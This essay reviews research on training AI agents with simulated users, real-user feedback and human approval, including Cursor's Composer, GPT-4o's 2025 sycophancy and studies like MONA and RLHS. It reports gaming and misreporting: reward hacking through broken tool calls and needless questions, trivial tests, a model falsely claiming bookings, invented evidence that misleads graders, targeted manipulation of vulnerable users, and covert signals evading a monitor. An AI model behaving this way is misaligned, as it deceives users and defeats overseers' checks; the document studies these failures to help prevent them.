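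The researchers scored simulated users from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled people, combining six measures that covered the users' behaviour, the agent's success rate and the ratings users gave the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people but did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. An agent trained with these simulators would get little practice handling impatience or missing information.

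The automatic check on the company's records also predicted people's judgments poorly. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Some people may have missed errors in records they could not see, and the benchmark has known faults. Even so, a more realistic simulator would not correct a reward that does not measure the customer's experience.

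An agent can do worse with simulated users than with real people on some tasks, and better on others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks by how often an agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five. Part of the difference on the tasks it had always failed may be chance, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail all five attempts about a third of the time.

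The average difference between simulated and real success rates was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 percentage points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points). The agent also succeeded less often with the first group (39.4% against 50.6%). Training on simulated users could preserve this disparity, because the agent would get little practice with the people it serves worst.

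### Can developers tell a good simulator from a bad one?

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested existing measures of simulator quality by planting ten kinds of fault in a simulator, such as pursuing the wrong goal or accepting broken work. Of four published sets of measures, two detected six of the faults, one detected five and one detected none. None of the four detected when the simulated user favoured a particular agent. One set almost always scored groups of simulated users instructed to approve broken work higher than ordinary simulated users. If the simulated user's approval counts towards the reward, choosing a simulator by these scores could teach an agent to deliver broken work.

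The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten faults, although they designed it with such faults in mind. One measure, which compares the overall behaviour of simulated and real users, did not detect simulated users who stopped too early. The ordinary simulator talked for longer than people do, so cutting its conversations short made it look more realistic. When the researchers applied the full set to six simulators and 351 real sessions, no simulator came first on all three of its levels: ranking agents correctly, behaving like users in general, and behaving like a particular user.

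A more direct test is to train agents with different simulators and see which agent people prefer. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, did this with a 3-billion-parameter assistant. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. The other was the same model, further trained on the messages of real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both received only a short summary of what the user wanted, not a finished article.

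In a writing study, 283 participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the imitating simulator 58.1% of the time. On a separate benchmark of real requests, the imitating simulator's advantage was largest in open-ended work such as creative writing and was not significant in mathematics or coding. Using a larger simulator brought a significant improvement only with the imitating kind.

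The first result seems to conflict with CollabLLM, which also used a role-playing simulator and did help people. Differences in the studies' models, rewards or evaluation methods may explain this. Suh and colleagues asked participants to choose between two replies at every turn, which can make a question look worse than a draft, so their study may have undervalued an assistant that asks good questions. In the CollabLLM study, Wu and colleagues had each participant use one assistant for a whole conversation.

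### Simulators trained on real users

Training on real users' messages does not guarantee a realistic simulator. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested four models trained to simulate users or to write like people. These scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the likeness index, below the best general-purpose models. One of them, UserLM-8B, was built in much the same way as Suh and colleagues' successful simulator, but it scored only 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A simulator may imitate ordinary chat well but fail to follow detailed instructions about a flight booking, so a developer has to test it on the kind of work the agent will do.

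*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to simulate people, using both their messages and their own accounts of why they wrote each one and how they reacted to the replies. Further training rewarded the model for showing 13 kinds of difficult behaviour at plausible moments, such as withholding its criteria or failing to answer a question clearly. The version with 9 billion parameters scored 94.0 on a measure of how closely simulated conversations match real ones, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5.

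Phan and colleagues report that an agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded with 63.6% of real users on τ-bench and with 82.4% to 84.4% of users simulated by frontier models. With models trained specifically to simulate users, the agent's success rate was within 10.3 points of its rate with real users. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with people using an older agent, GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, some of the gap between real and simulated users comes from the newer agent being better.

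Agents trained with MIMESIS as the simulated user did better with all nine other simulators they were tested with than agents trained with GPT-5.5, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. A further method raised the average to 31.1 by using the private thoughts that MIMESIS writes before each message. A coaching model turns these thoughts into a short note on how the agent could have replied better, and training gives more weight to the parts of the agent's reply that become more probable once the note is added. The agent doesn't get these notes after training.

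All nine test users were simulated, so these results don't show that people would prefer the agents trained with MIMESIS. Cursor avoids this uncertainty by training on its real users. Unlike CollabLLM's fixed articles, MIMESIS can gradually change its demands during the conversation, which is one of its 13 behaviours. But it does so because training rewarded it, whereas the manager changed her demands because the second draft taught her something about her decision.

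## Can an agent learn from the people who use it?

People react to an agent's work as they use it. They keep an edit or undo it, complain, repeat a request or move on to something else. A company that records these reactions can train on them without paying raters or building a simulated user. Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, this way, having first tried the method on a simpler model.

### From single suggestions to a whole agent

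The simpler model is Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. As Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the reward has to discourage bad suggestions without discouraging all of them. In their simplified version, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion has an expected reward of

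0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should show it only if p is above 25%. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, which provides plenty of feedback. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, people accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) applies the same idea to Composer, a model that writes and edits code over many steps. Cursor releases a version of the model and records how people respond to its work in the editor. It turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards and uses them to adjust the model's weights. If the new version does not do significantly worse than the old one on automatic tests, Cursor releases it and repeats the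 cycle, which takes about five hours.

The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's engineers. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), a typical CursorBench request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks, but its solution changes far more code. Other tests cover ambiguous requests, interruptions, and questions that need an answer but no code edit.

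The cycle has to be fast because the data should be on-policy, meaning they come from the same version of the model being trained. The update formula averages over the current model's behaviour, so reactions to an older version can skew the update. Suppose users complain that Composer explains its changes too briefly, and one update fixes this. Further training on the old complaints would keep lengthening explanations that were already long enough. Jackson and colleagues cite this kind of over-optimisation as a reason to avoid older data.

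Even with fresh data, this is an inefficient way to learn. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides infrastructure for the training, points out that an agent can attempt a simulated task 16 or even 128 times but a real request only once. With a single attempt, there is no average for that request to use as a baseline. Suppose Composer succeeds on 90% of easy requests and 20% of hard ones, and the two are equally common. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, a failure on a hard request is 0.2 below the average for that request but 0.55 below the average for all requests. Training against the overall average can therefore penalize the agent's actions on a hard request too heavily. These errors cancel out only over very large batches.

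People also stop using a poor model, and then it gets no feedback. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says in the podcast that real-time training can therefore improve a good model but cannot create one. Cursor first trains Composer on simulated tasks.

Cursor tested the newly trained version of Composer 1.5 on some of the users who let the editor choose their model. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues report no margins of error. The first two measures probably resemble the reward, so an agent that had learned to exploit the reward might do well on them too.

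### Broken commands and needless questions

Composer learned two ways to avoid penalties without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but the way training works may be enough to explain them. On hard tasks, valid calls often led to a negative reward, so training made them less likely. Other outputs then had to become more likely, and training never penalised broken calls. Cursor fixed the reward by counting broken calls as negative examples.

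The second way was subtler because it looked like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer could not lose reward for code it did not write, so it learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky. An agent should sometimes do this, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to a quirk in the reward but do not describe the quirk.

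A reward that ignored the user's time would have the same effect. If answering had taken none of the manager's time in the earlier calculation, the agent should have asked unless it was completely certain. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward.

This episode also makes the 2.28% figure harder to interpret. If an agent avoids risky edits, a larger share of its remaining edits will survive, so the figure means little without the number of edits the agent made.

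### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in real-time training but is also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, cheating produces a higher score. Real users need working code and will object when they don't get it, so each hack leads to a bug report. The researchers also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model, which is true but assumes the reward has no gaps.

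Cursor's experience only partly supports the argument. The company discovered the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits, not from users' complaints. The broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the annoyance didn't affect the reward.

Developers can sometimes catch a model cheating in a simulation. Cursor's monitoring tools detected Composer 2.5 recovering deleted code from a leftover cache. While training Composer 2 on simulated tasks, the company also noticed the model writing long chains of reasoning in code comments or using the terminal for everything, and added rewards to correct these habits.

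Users can object only to what they notice. A less experienced programmer may keep a change because it works today, when a maintainer might see that it will cause trouble later. In the customer service study, people could not see the company's records and may have missed errors in them. Users may also like behaviour that is bad for them, as OpenAI found in 2025 with a flattering version of GPT-4o.

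The argument is stronger for tricks that work only in simulations. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake and will then try tricks that earn more reward there. Training on real use removes this particular problem because the agent learns in the conditions in which people use it.

### Learning from what users say

When someone undoes an edit, the agent learns that something was wrong but not what. A message can explain the problem, but early methods reduced even messages to simple signals. In *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) asked people to vote on a chatbot's replies, but people voted too rarely to provide a good training signal. The chatbot trained on these votes did not receive more upvotes than the other chatbots. Training on the sentiment of people's messages, a more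 plentiful signal, worked better.

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) tried other signals, such as whether the user replied and how long the reply was, and described them all as coarse proxies. A long reply may show that someone is enjoying a chat, but the manager might write one to list everything wrong with her report.

In the Meta study *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) train on the content of users' messages. They had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat. In 26.5% of them, people asked the chatbot to try again and gave some feedback. Another 4.8% repeated a request without feedback, and only 1.3% expressed satisfaction. The rest were first requests or new ones.

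The first method has the model rewrite a disappointing reply using the feedback, then trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. The second method also works for requests that received no feedback. A language model summarises the user's past conversations as a "persona", for example someone who likes statistics. A reward model then uses the persona to pick the best and worst of 64 replies, and training teaches the model to prefer the best to the worst.

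To test both methods, OpenAI's o3 compared a small Llama model's replies with the ones ChatGPT had originally given, judging them as the user might have:

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| New replies written without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites based on the user's feedback | 52.0% |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 47.9% |
| Rewards based on the persona | 51.3% |

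The users' feedback accounted for only 5.7 of the 19.5 points that the first method gained. Ten people who had not made the requests themselves also compared replies. They preferred the two trained models' replies to the untrained model's 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

The feedback is also very noisy, because people write unclear requests, contradict themselves and sometimes push the model towards harmful answers. Jin and colleagues therefore used a reward model to discard poor examples, including rewrites that scored lower than the original reply. In two sets of tests, the first method gained 23.4 and 17.7 points with this filter but only 2.5 and 3.3 without it. These results suggest that users' messages can supplement a reward model but not replace it.

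Some of the noise may come from the experiment itself. People were reacting to ChatGPT's replies, but the researchers replaced these with Llama's to avoid training on ChatGPT's output, so a complaint about the original reply might not apply to its replacement.

### How a model can teach itself from feedback

A model can often correct a reply once it has read the user's complaint. On-policy self-distillation uses this ability for training and needs neither a rewrite nor a reward model. In Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, the same model serves as student and teacher. The student writes a reply, and the user responds. The teacher is the model with the user's response added to its prompt. It does not write a new reply, but calculates how probable it would have found each token of the student's. The token's advantage is

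A = log(q / p)

where p is the student's probability for the token and q is the teacher's.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. Suppose the student gave "YES" a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.9, while the student gave the comma after it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05. The advantages are then about +0.12 for "YES" and −2.3 for the comma, so training slightly reinforces the answer and strongly discourages the model from continuing past it. With a single reward for the whole reply, training could not treat the two tokens differently. The hints that Cursor used to train Composer 2.5 work the same way, except that the extra information comes from the developer instead of the user.

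Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen because they contained feedback, and separately on 14,000 random ones:

| Benchmark | Before training | Conversations with feedback | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
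| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were small, and with random conversations they shrank by about half or disappeared. But irrelevant follow-up messages did little harm. If a user receives a draft email and then asks for 27 × 4, the question barely changes the probabilities the teacher assigns to the email, so the advantages are close to zero. By contrast, training a smaller model to imitate the chatbot's replies in the feedback conversations lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

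GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the replies in these conversations, so the experiment was not on-policy. It is evidence that the signal is useful, but a model that learns from reactions to its own replies might do better or worse.

The teacher's extra information can also be a problem. After the first draft of the market report, the manager asked why two competitors had left. A teacher given this request would favour a first draft about the competitors, although she only wanted one after reading thirty pages on market size. The teacher also has no need to ask what she wants, because her answer is already in its input. This training could therefore discourage useful questions, though the experiments did not test this.

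*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) gives the teacher and the student the same hypotheses about the user's preferences, based on earlier conversations, to make it easier for the student to learn from the teacher. This should help with lasting preferences, but only the teacher sees the user's next message, so it would still have information about wishes that the student could not have predicted.

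### Learning on the job

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents work for hours on their own, because people would be judging a finished result. The feedback would also be harder to keep on-policy. If it took a week to arrive and Cursor kept its five-hour cycle, Cursor would have replaced the model more than thirty times by then. Cassano expects Cursor will have to lengthen the cycle. For the market report, the most important feedback is whether waiting a year was the right decision, and the manager may not know that until the year is over.

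The manager also provides very little data, because she may order only a few reports a year, while a company can collect a great deal of feedback on how people like their code. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from 10 with the same amount of data, so a model seems to learn more from many people than from long experience with a few.

An agent may need much less data to learn simple preferences. In another experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model with a simulated user who liked concise, casual summaries for beginners. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred its summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's preferences flipped after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. But the same language model played the user and judged the summaries. Describing the preferences in the prompt worked nearly as well as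 training, so retraining may add little when someone can state the preferences in a sentence.

Dwarkesh Patel is optimistic that agents will learn from their work. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he imagines an agent at the end of 2027 that works alongside someone for a week and then gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, training would transfer what the agent learned that week into the underlying model's weights, possibly by self-distillation. Patel thinks AI will by then improve mainly through this kind of experience.

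Patel accepts that current methods need too much data. Tab, for example, learns the same thing from all its users, and he knows of no model that has learned different things for different people in this way. Self-distillation might learn more from each session because it scores every token. He also suggests a more speculative method called "dreaming", where the agent builds a simulation of its user's work and practises in it.

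The published experiments on self-distillation from users cover conversations rather than week-long tasks. In a long task, the teacher's advice becomes less useful after the student makes a mistake, because the teacher would not have got into that situation. Patel thinks the teacher could solve this by rewriting the work from the mistake onward. Relying on a single thumbs up is a more serious weakness, because it would approve everything the agent learned that week, including bad habits the person never noticed.

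### Whose work the model learns from

Training on real use means training on people's work, which may be confidential. Cursor's Privacy Mode keeps users' code out of training and is on by default for teams. When it is off, the company may store and train on prompts, code and editing actions, according to terms that ConductAtlas archived in September 2026. The default protects businesses, but it probably also means that Composer learns more from individuals than from large teams, whose code and habits may differ.

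The company that holds the data can also be sold. *Cursor is now a part of SpaceX* (Cursor, 2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. The product has since become Grok Build, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). In October, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported on an internal inquiry that began before the purchase was complete. The inquiry does not prove that any data reached SpaceX, but people who had agreed to help Cursor improve its editor may not have expected the question to come up.

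Some users may also give feedback in bad faith. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that people could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour through repeated interaction, and that their own method cannot distinguish such feedback from honest feedback. If everyone shares one model, the damage would extend to other users.

### Reviewing a model that keeps changing

A five-hour cycle allows four releases a day, so people can't examine each version closely. Automatic tests find only the problems that someone thought to test for. For instance, Cursor's tests for Composer 2 check that the agent doesn't edit code when the user has only asked a question. An agent that avoided edits by asking the user needless questions would pass.

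Small declines can also add up unnoticed if developers compare each version only with the one before it. A loss of 0.2% per release would look like noise, but it would add up to 18% after 100 releases, or about three weeks. Developers could catch this by also comparing each version with a fixed older one, if they had a test for the declining quality.

Human review is much slower. If outside evaluators spent even one working week on a version of Composer, Cursor could have replaced it before they finished.

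## What goes wrong when people's approval is the reward, and can it be repaired?

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users were then using, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update.

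OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

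A small change in the reward weights can cause such a shift. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a share w of the reward, the honest reply scores 0.8 − 0.2w and the flattering one 0.7 + 0.2w. The flattering reply scores higher once w is above 0.25, so a developer who raised w gradually might see no problem until then.

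OpenAI's automatic test results looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial's measures included thumbs ratings, so flattery could improve the results for the same reason it had raised the reward. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

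Since then, OpenAI has been adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when user trials look good, and that it would give expert testers' impressions more weight. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would come closer to fixing the cause, but long-term satisfaction is much harder to measure than a click.

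### When wrong answers become more convincing

Flattery is fairly easy to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training on approval also makes a model's mistakes harder to notice. They used tasks with known answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct. One 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another of the same size wrote programs.

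The rewards imitated human judgement. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

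| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. The programming model wrote tangled code that people found hard to read, so they relied on their own tests, which the code often passed. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they had not become careless.

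In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the experiment. The training software cut the passages so short that, in 86% to 88% of cases, the model did not have enough information to work out the answer and could do little but guess. The reward model did not get the passage at all, so it could judge only how plausible the model's argument sounded.

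The reviewers repeated the question-answering training that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw reward hacking. When they restored the missing-information faults but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. The software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but the reviewers did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study.

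Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long sources. The second argument has some force for open-ended work, because the manager wouldn't check every source in a market report either. But she would catch some mistakes, and an agent that can read the sources could also win her approval by being right. The original result is therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training leads models to mislead people. It is more informative about what a model learns when it can't find the answer and its grader can't check it.

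### Learning which users to manipulate

Unlike most hired raters, users tell the model about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would learn to exploit this information. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, talk to simulated users who gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They trained the model on these ratings, then repeated the process with the updated model.

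In one setting, a user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly to replies that mentioned an error, so the model learned to claim that it had made the booking. In another, users treated the model as a therapist and told it, for example, that they wanted to take drugs. They rewarded it for encouraging them, and it learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

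Few real users would reward such encouragement, so the researchers reduced the share who did to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Suppose encouragement earns 1 from these users and 0 from the rest, and good advice earns the reverse. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.98, while giving each group what it rewards earns 1.00. A company would probably not notice a 0.02 rise in overall satisfaction, but training can still find the higher-reward strategy.

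Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem. When 2% of users were open to manipulation, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and started talking people out of them, for instance asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

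The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, and they describe one of their settings as unrealistic. They found similar effects in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, but they ran no experiments with real people. The study therefore doesn't show how many people would reward a model for harming them, though it does suggest that a company can't rely on such people being rare.

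*Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers some newer evidence from real conversations. It examines thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude that a classifier had flagged as potentially disempowering, meaning roughly that they might weaken people's hold on their own beliefs, values or decisions. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average, and this was consistent across subjects. The study did not train a model on the ratings, and the people who leave ratings may not be typical, but it warns that training on such ratings could create bad incentives.

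### Why approval and benefit come apart

People judge an agent's work by what they can see and what they expect to follow from it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express this as a difference between two averages. In simplified form, a person's rating reflects

Σ b(s) × u(s)

while the benefit she can really expect is

Σ p(s) × u(s)

Here u(s) is what an outcome s is worth to her, b(s) is how likely she thinks it is after talking to the agent, and p(s) is how likely it really is. An agent can raise the rating by making good outcomes more likely or by making her too optimistic.

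Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. A set with 8K is worth 1 to her, and one without it is worth −1. If a chatbot leaves her 90% sure that a set has 8K when it doesn't, she expects a benefit of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but its real value is −1. The manager could make the same mistake with a market report that sounds more certain than its evidence allows.

Training can turn a slight bias in ratings into a large bias in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this process from people's comparisons to the learned reward and then to the model. A simplified case gives an idea of the size of the effect. Many training methods penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. The best solution under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each reply by

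e^(r/β)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose half the model's replies to a mistaken user agree with the mistake, and raters prefer these replies 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this preference into a score difference of 0.2. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e², or about 7.4, so the model agrees 88% of the time. The paper proposes a correction that keeps the model as close as possible to the normally trained one without letting it agree with users more often than it did before training.

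Hiring more raters does not necessarily correct for bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people working under the same conditions may share a bias. Developers often check ratings by measuring how well raters agree, so a shared bias would make the biased ratings look reliable.

### Waiting until people know the consequences

Liang and colleagues propose asking for a rating only after the person has learned what happened. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could expose people to harm, so the researchers simulate the consequences. In their main experiments, a chatbot advises a simulated shopper, who decides whether to buy something. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has 8K, and the shopper rates the advice based on that outcome. The outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot can't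 improve it by exaggerating.

To test the method with people, the researchers trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on immediate ratings and another on ratings given with hindsight. Each of 200 participants then shopped with one of the two. Participants rated the chatbot, and those who had bought something found out whether it met the requirements they had been given. All participants then rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return their purchase, and the researchers used these returns to measure regret.

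| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned the outcome. A company that relied on immediate ratings, as OpenAI partly did with GPT-4o, could not have known that one chatbot was leaving its customers worse off. The model trained with hindsight also hallucinated less on a separate benchmark, although it had trained only on shopping.

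Hindsight is unusually easy to simulate in the shop, because the outcome is mostly a fact from a product table. To give the manager useful hindsight, a simulator would have to predict whether waiting a year was the right decision. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation can remove the incentive to deceive, because the agent can't influence the simulation's errors. But an agent could still learn to give advice that works only in the simulation. They also acknowledge that tasks with long chains of cause and effect would need a more adaptive simulation.

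### Approving each step in advance

An agent that takes many steps can sometimes improve the apparent outcome by interfering with how others measure it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, therefore take nearly the opposite approach to Liang and colleagues. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come later as well as its own. With MONA, the agent chooses each action to raise only

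r + a

where r is the immediate reward and a is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment at Google DeepMind, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. If thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and the code then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones, the total reward is 1.5 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones. Ordinary training uses the total, so it favours trivial tests. MONA rewards the test-writing step only for the tests themselves, which earn 0.9 either way, so it doesn't favour trivial ones. In the experiment,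 ordinary training did produce trivial tests and poor code. The MONA model had a lower total reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

In another experiment, the model rewrote each loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

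The model did not learn to be subtle from the monitor's penalty. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still used hints. They think the model was already disinclined to name a nationality before training.

MONA works only if the approval is independent of the results. When the researchers based approval on how the task turned out after a frozen copy of the model finished it, the hidden signals returned. They therefore expect hindsight feedback to encourage multi-step cheating, though they accept it as a possible remedy for sycophancy. MONA can't prevent sycophancy, because a flattering reply wins approval in a single step. A developer who wants both protections can't simply combine the two methods, because hindsight feedback bases the reward on outcomes, which MONA has to exclude.

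MONA may also reduce performance, because an agent can't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer doesn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In open-ended work, overseers could fail to foresee the value of even ordinary steps, such as the thirty pages on market size that led the manager to her real question. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future agents whose plans people can't evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

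In practice, developers would probably have to train a model to give the approval, because people could not judge every step. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in a toy world where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In the original MONA data, an agent trained with a perfect overseer did what was intended 99.9% of the time and never cheated, while ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent also never cheated, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may have needed more training. Until the agent can do the task, the absence of cheating is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

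### Giving the grader more help

Approval would be a better reward if people noticed more mistakes. Wen and colleagues list several ways language models could help people find them, such as criticising an answer, writing tests for it, or arguing for opposing answers. In one study they cite, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. For naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it did so less often than it did alone.

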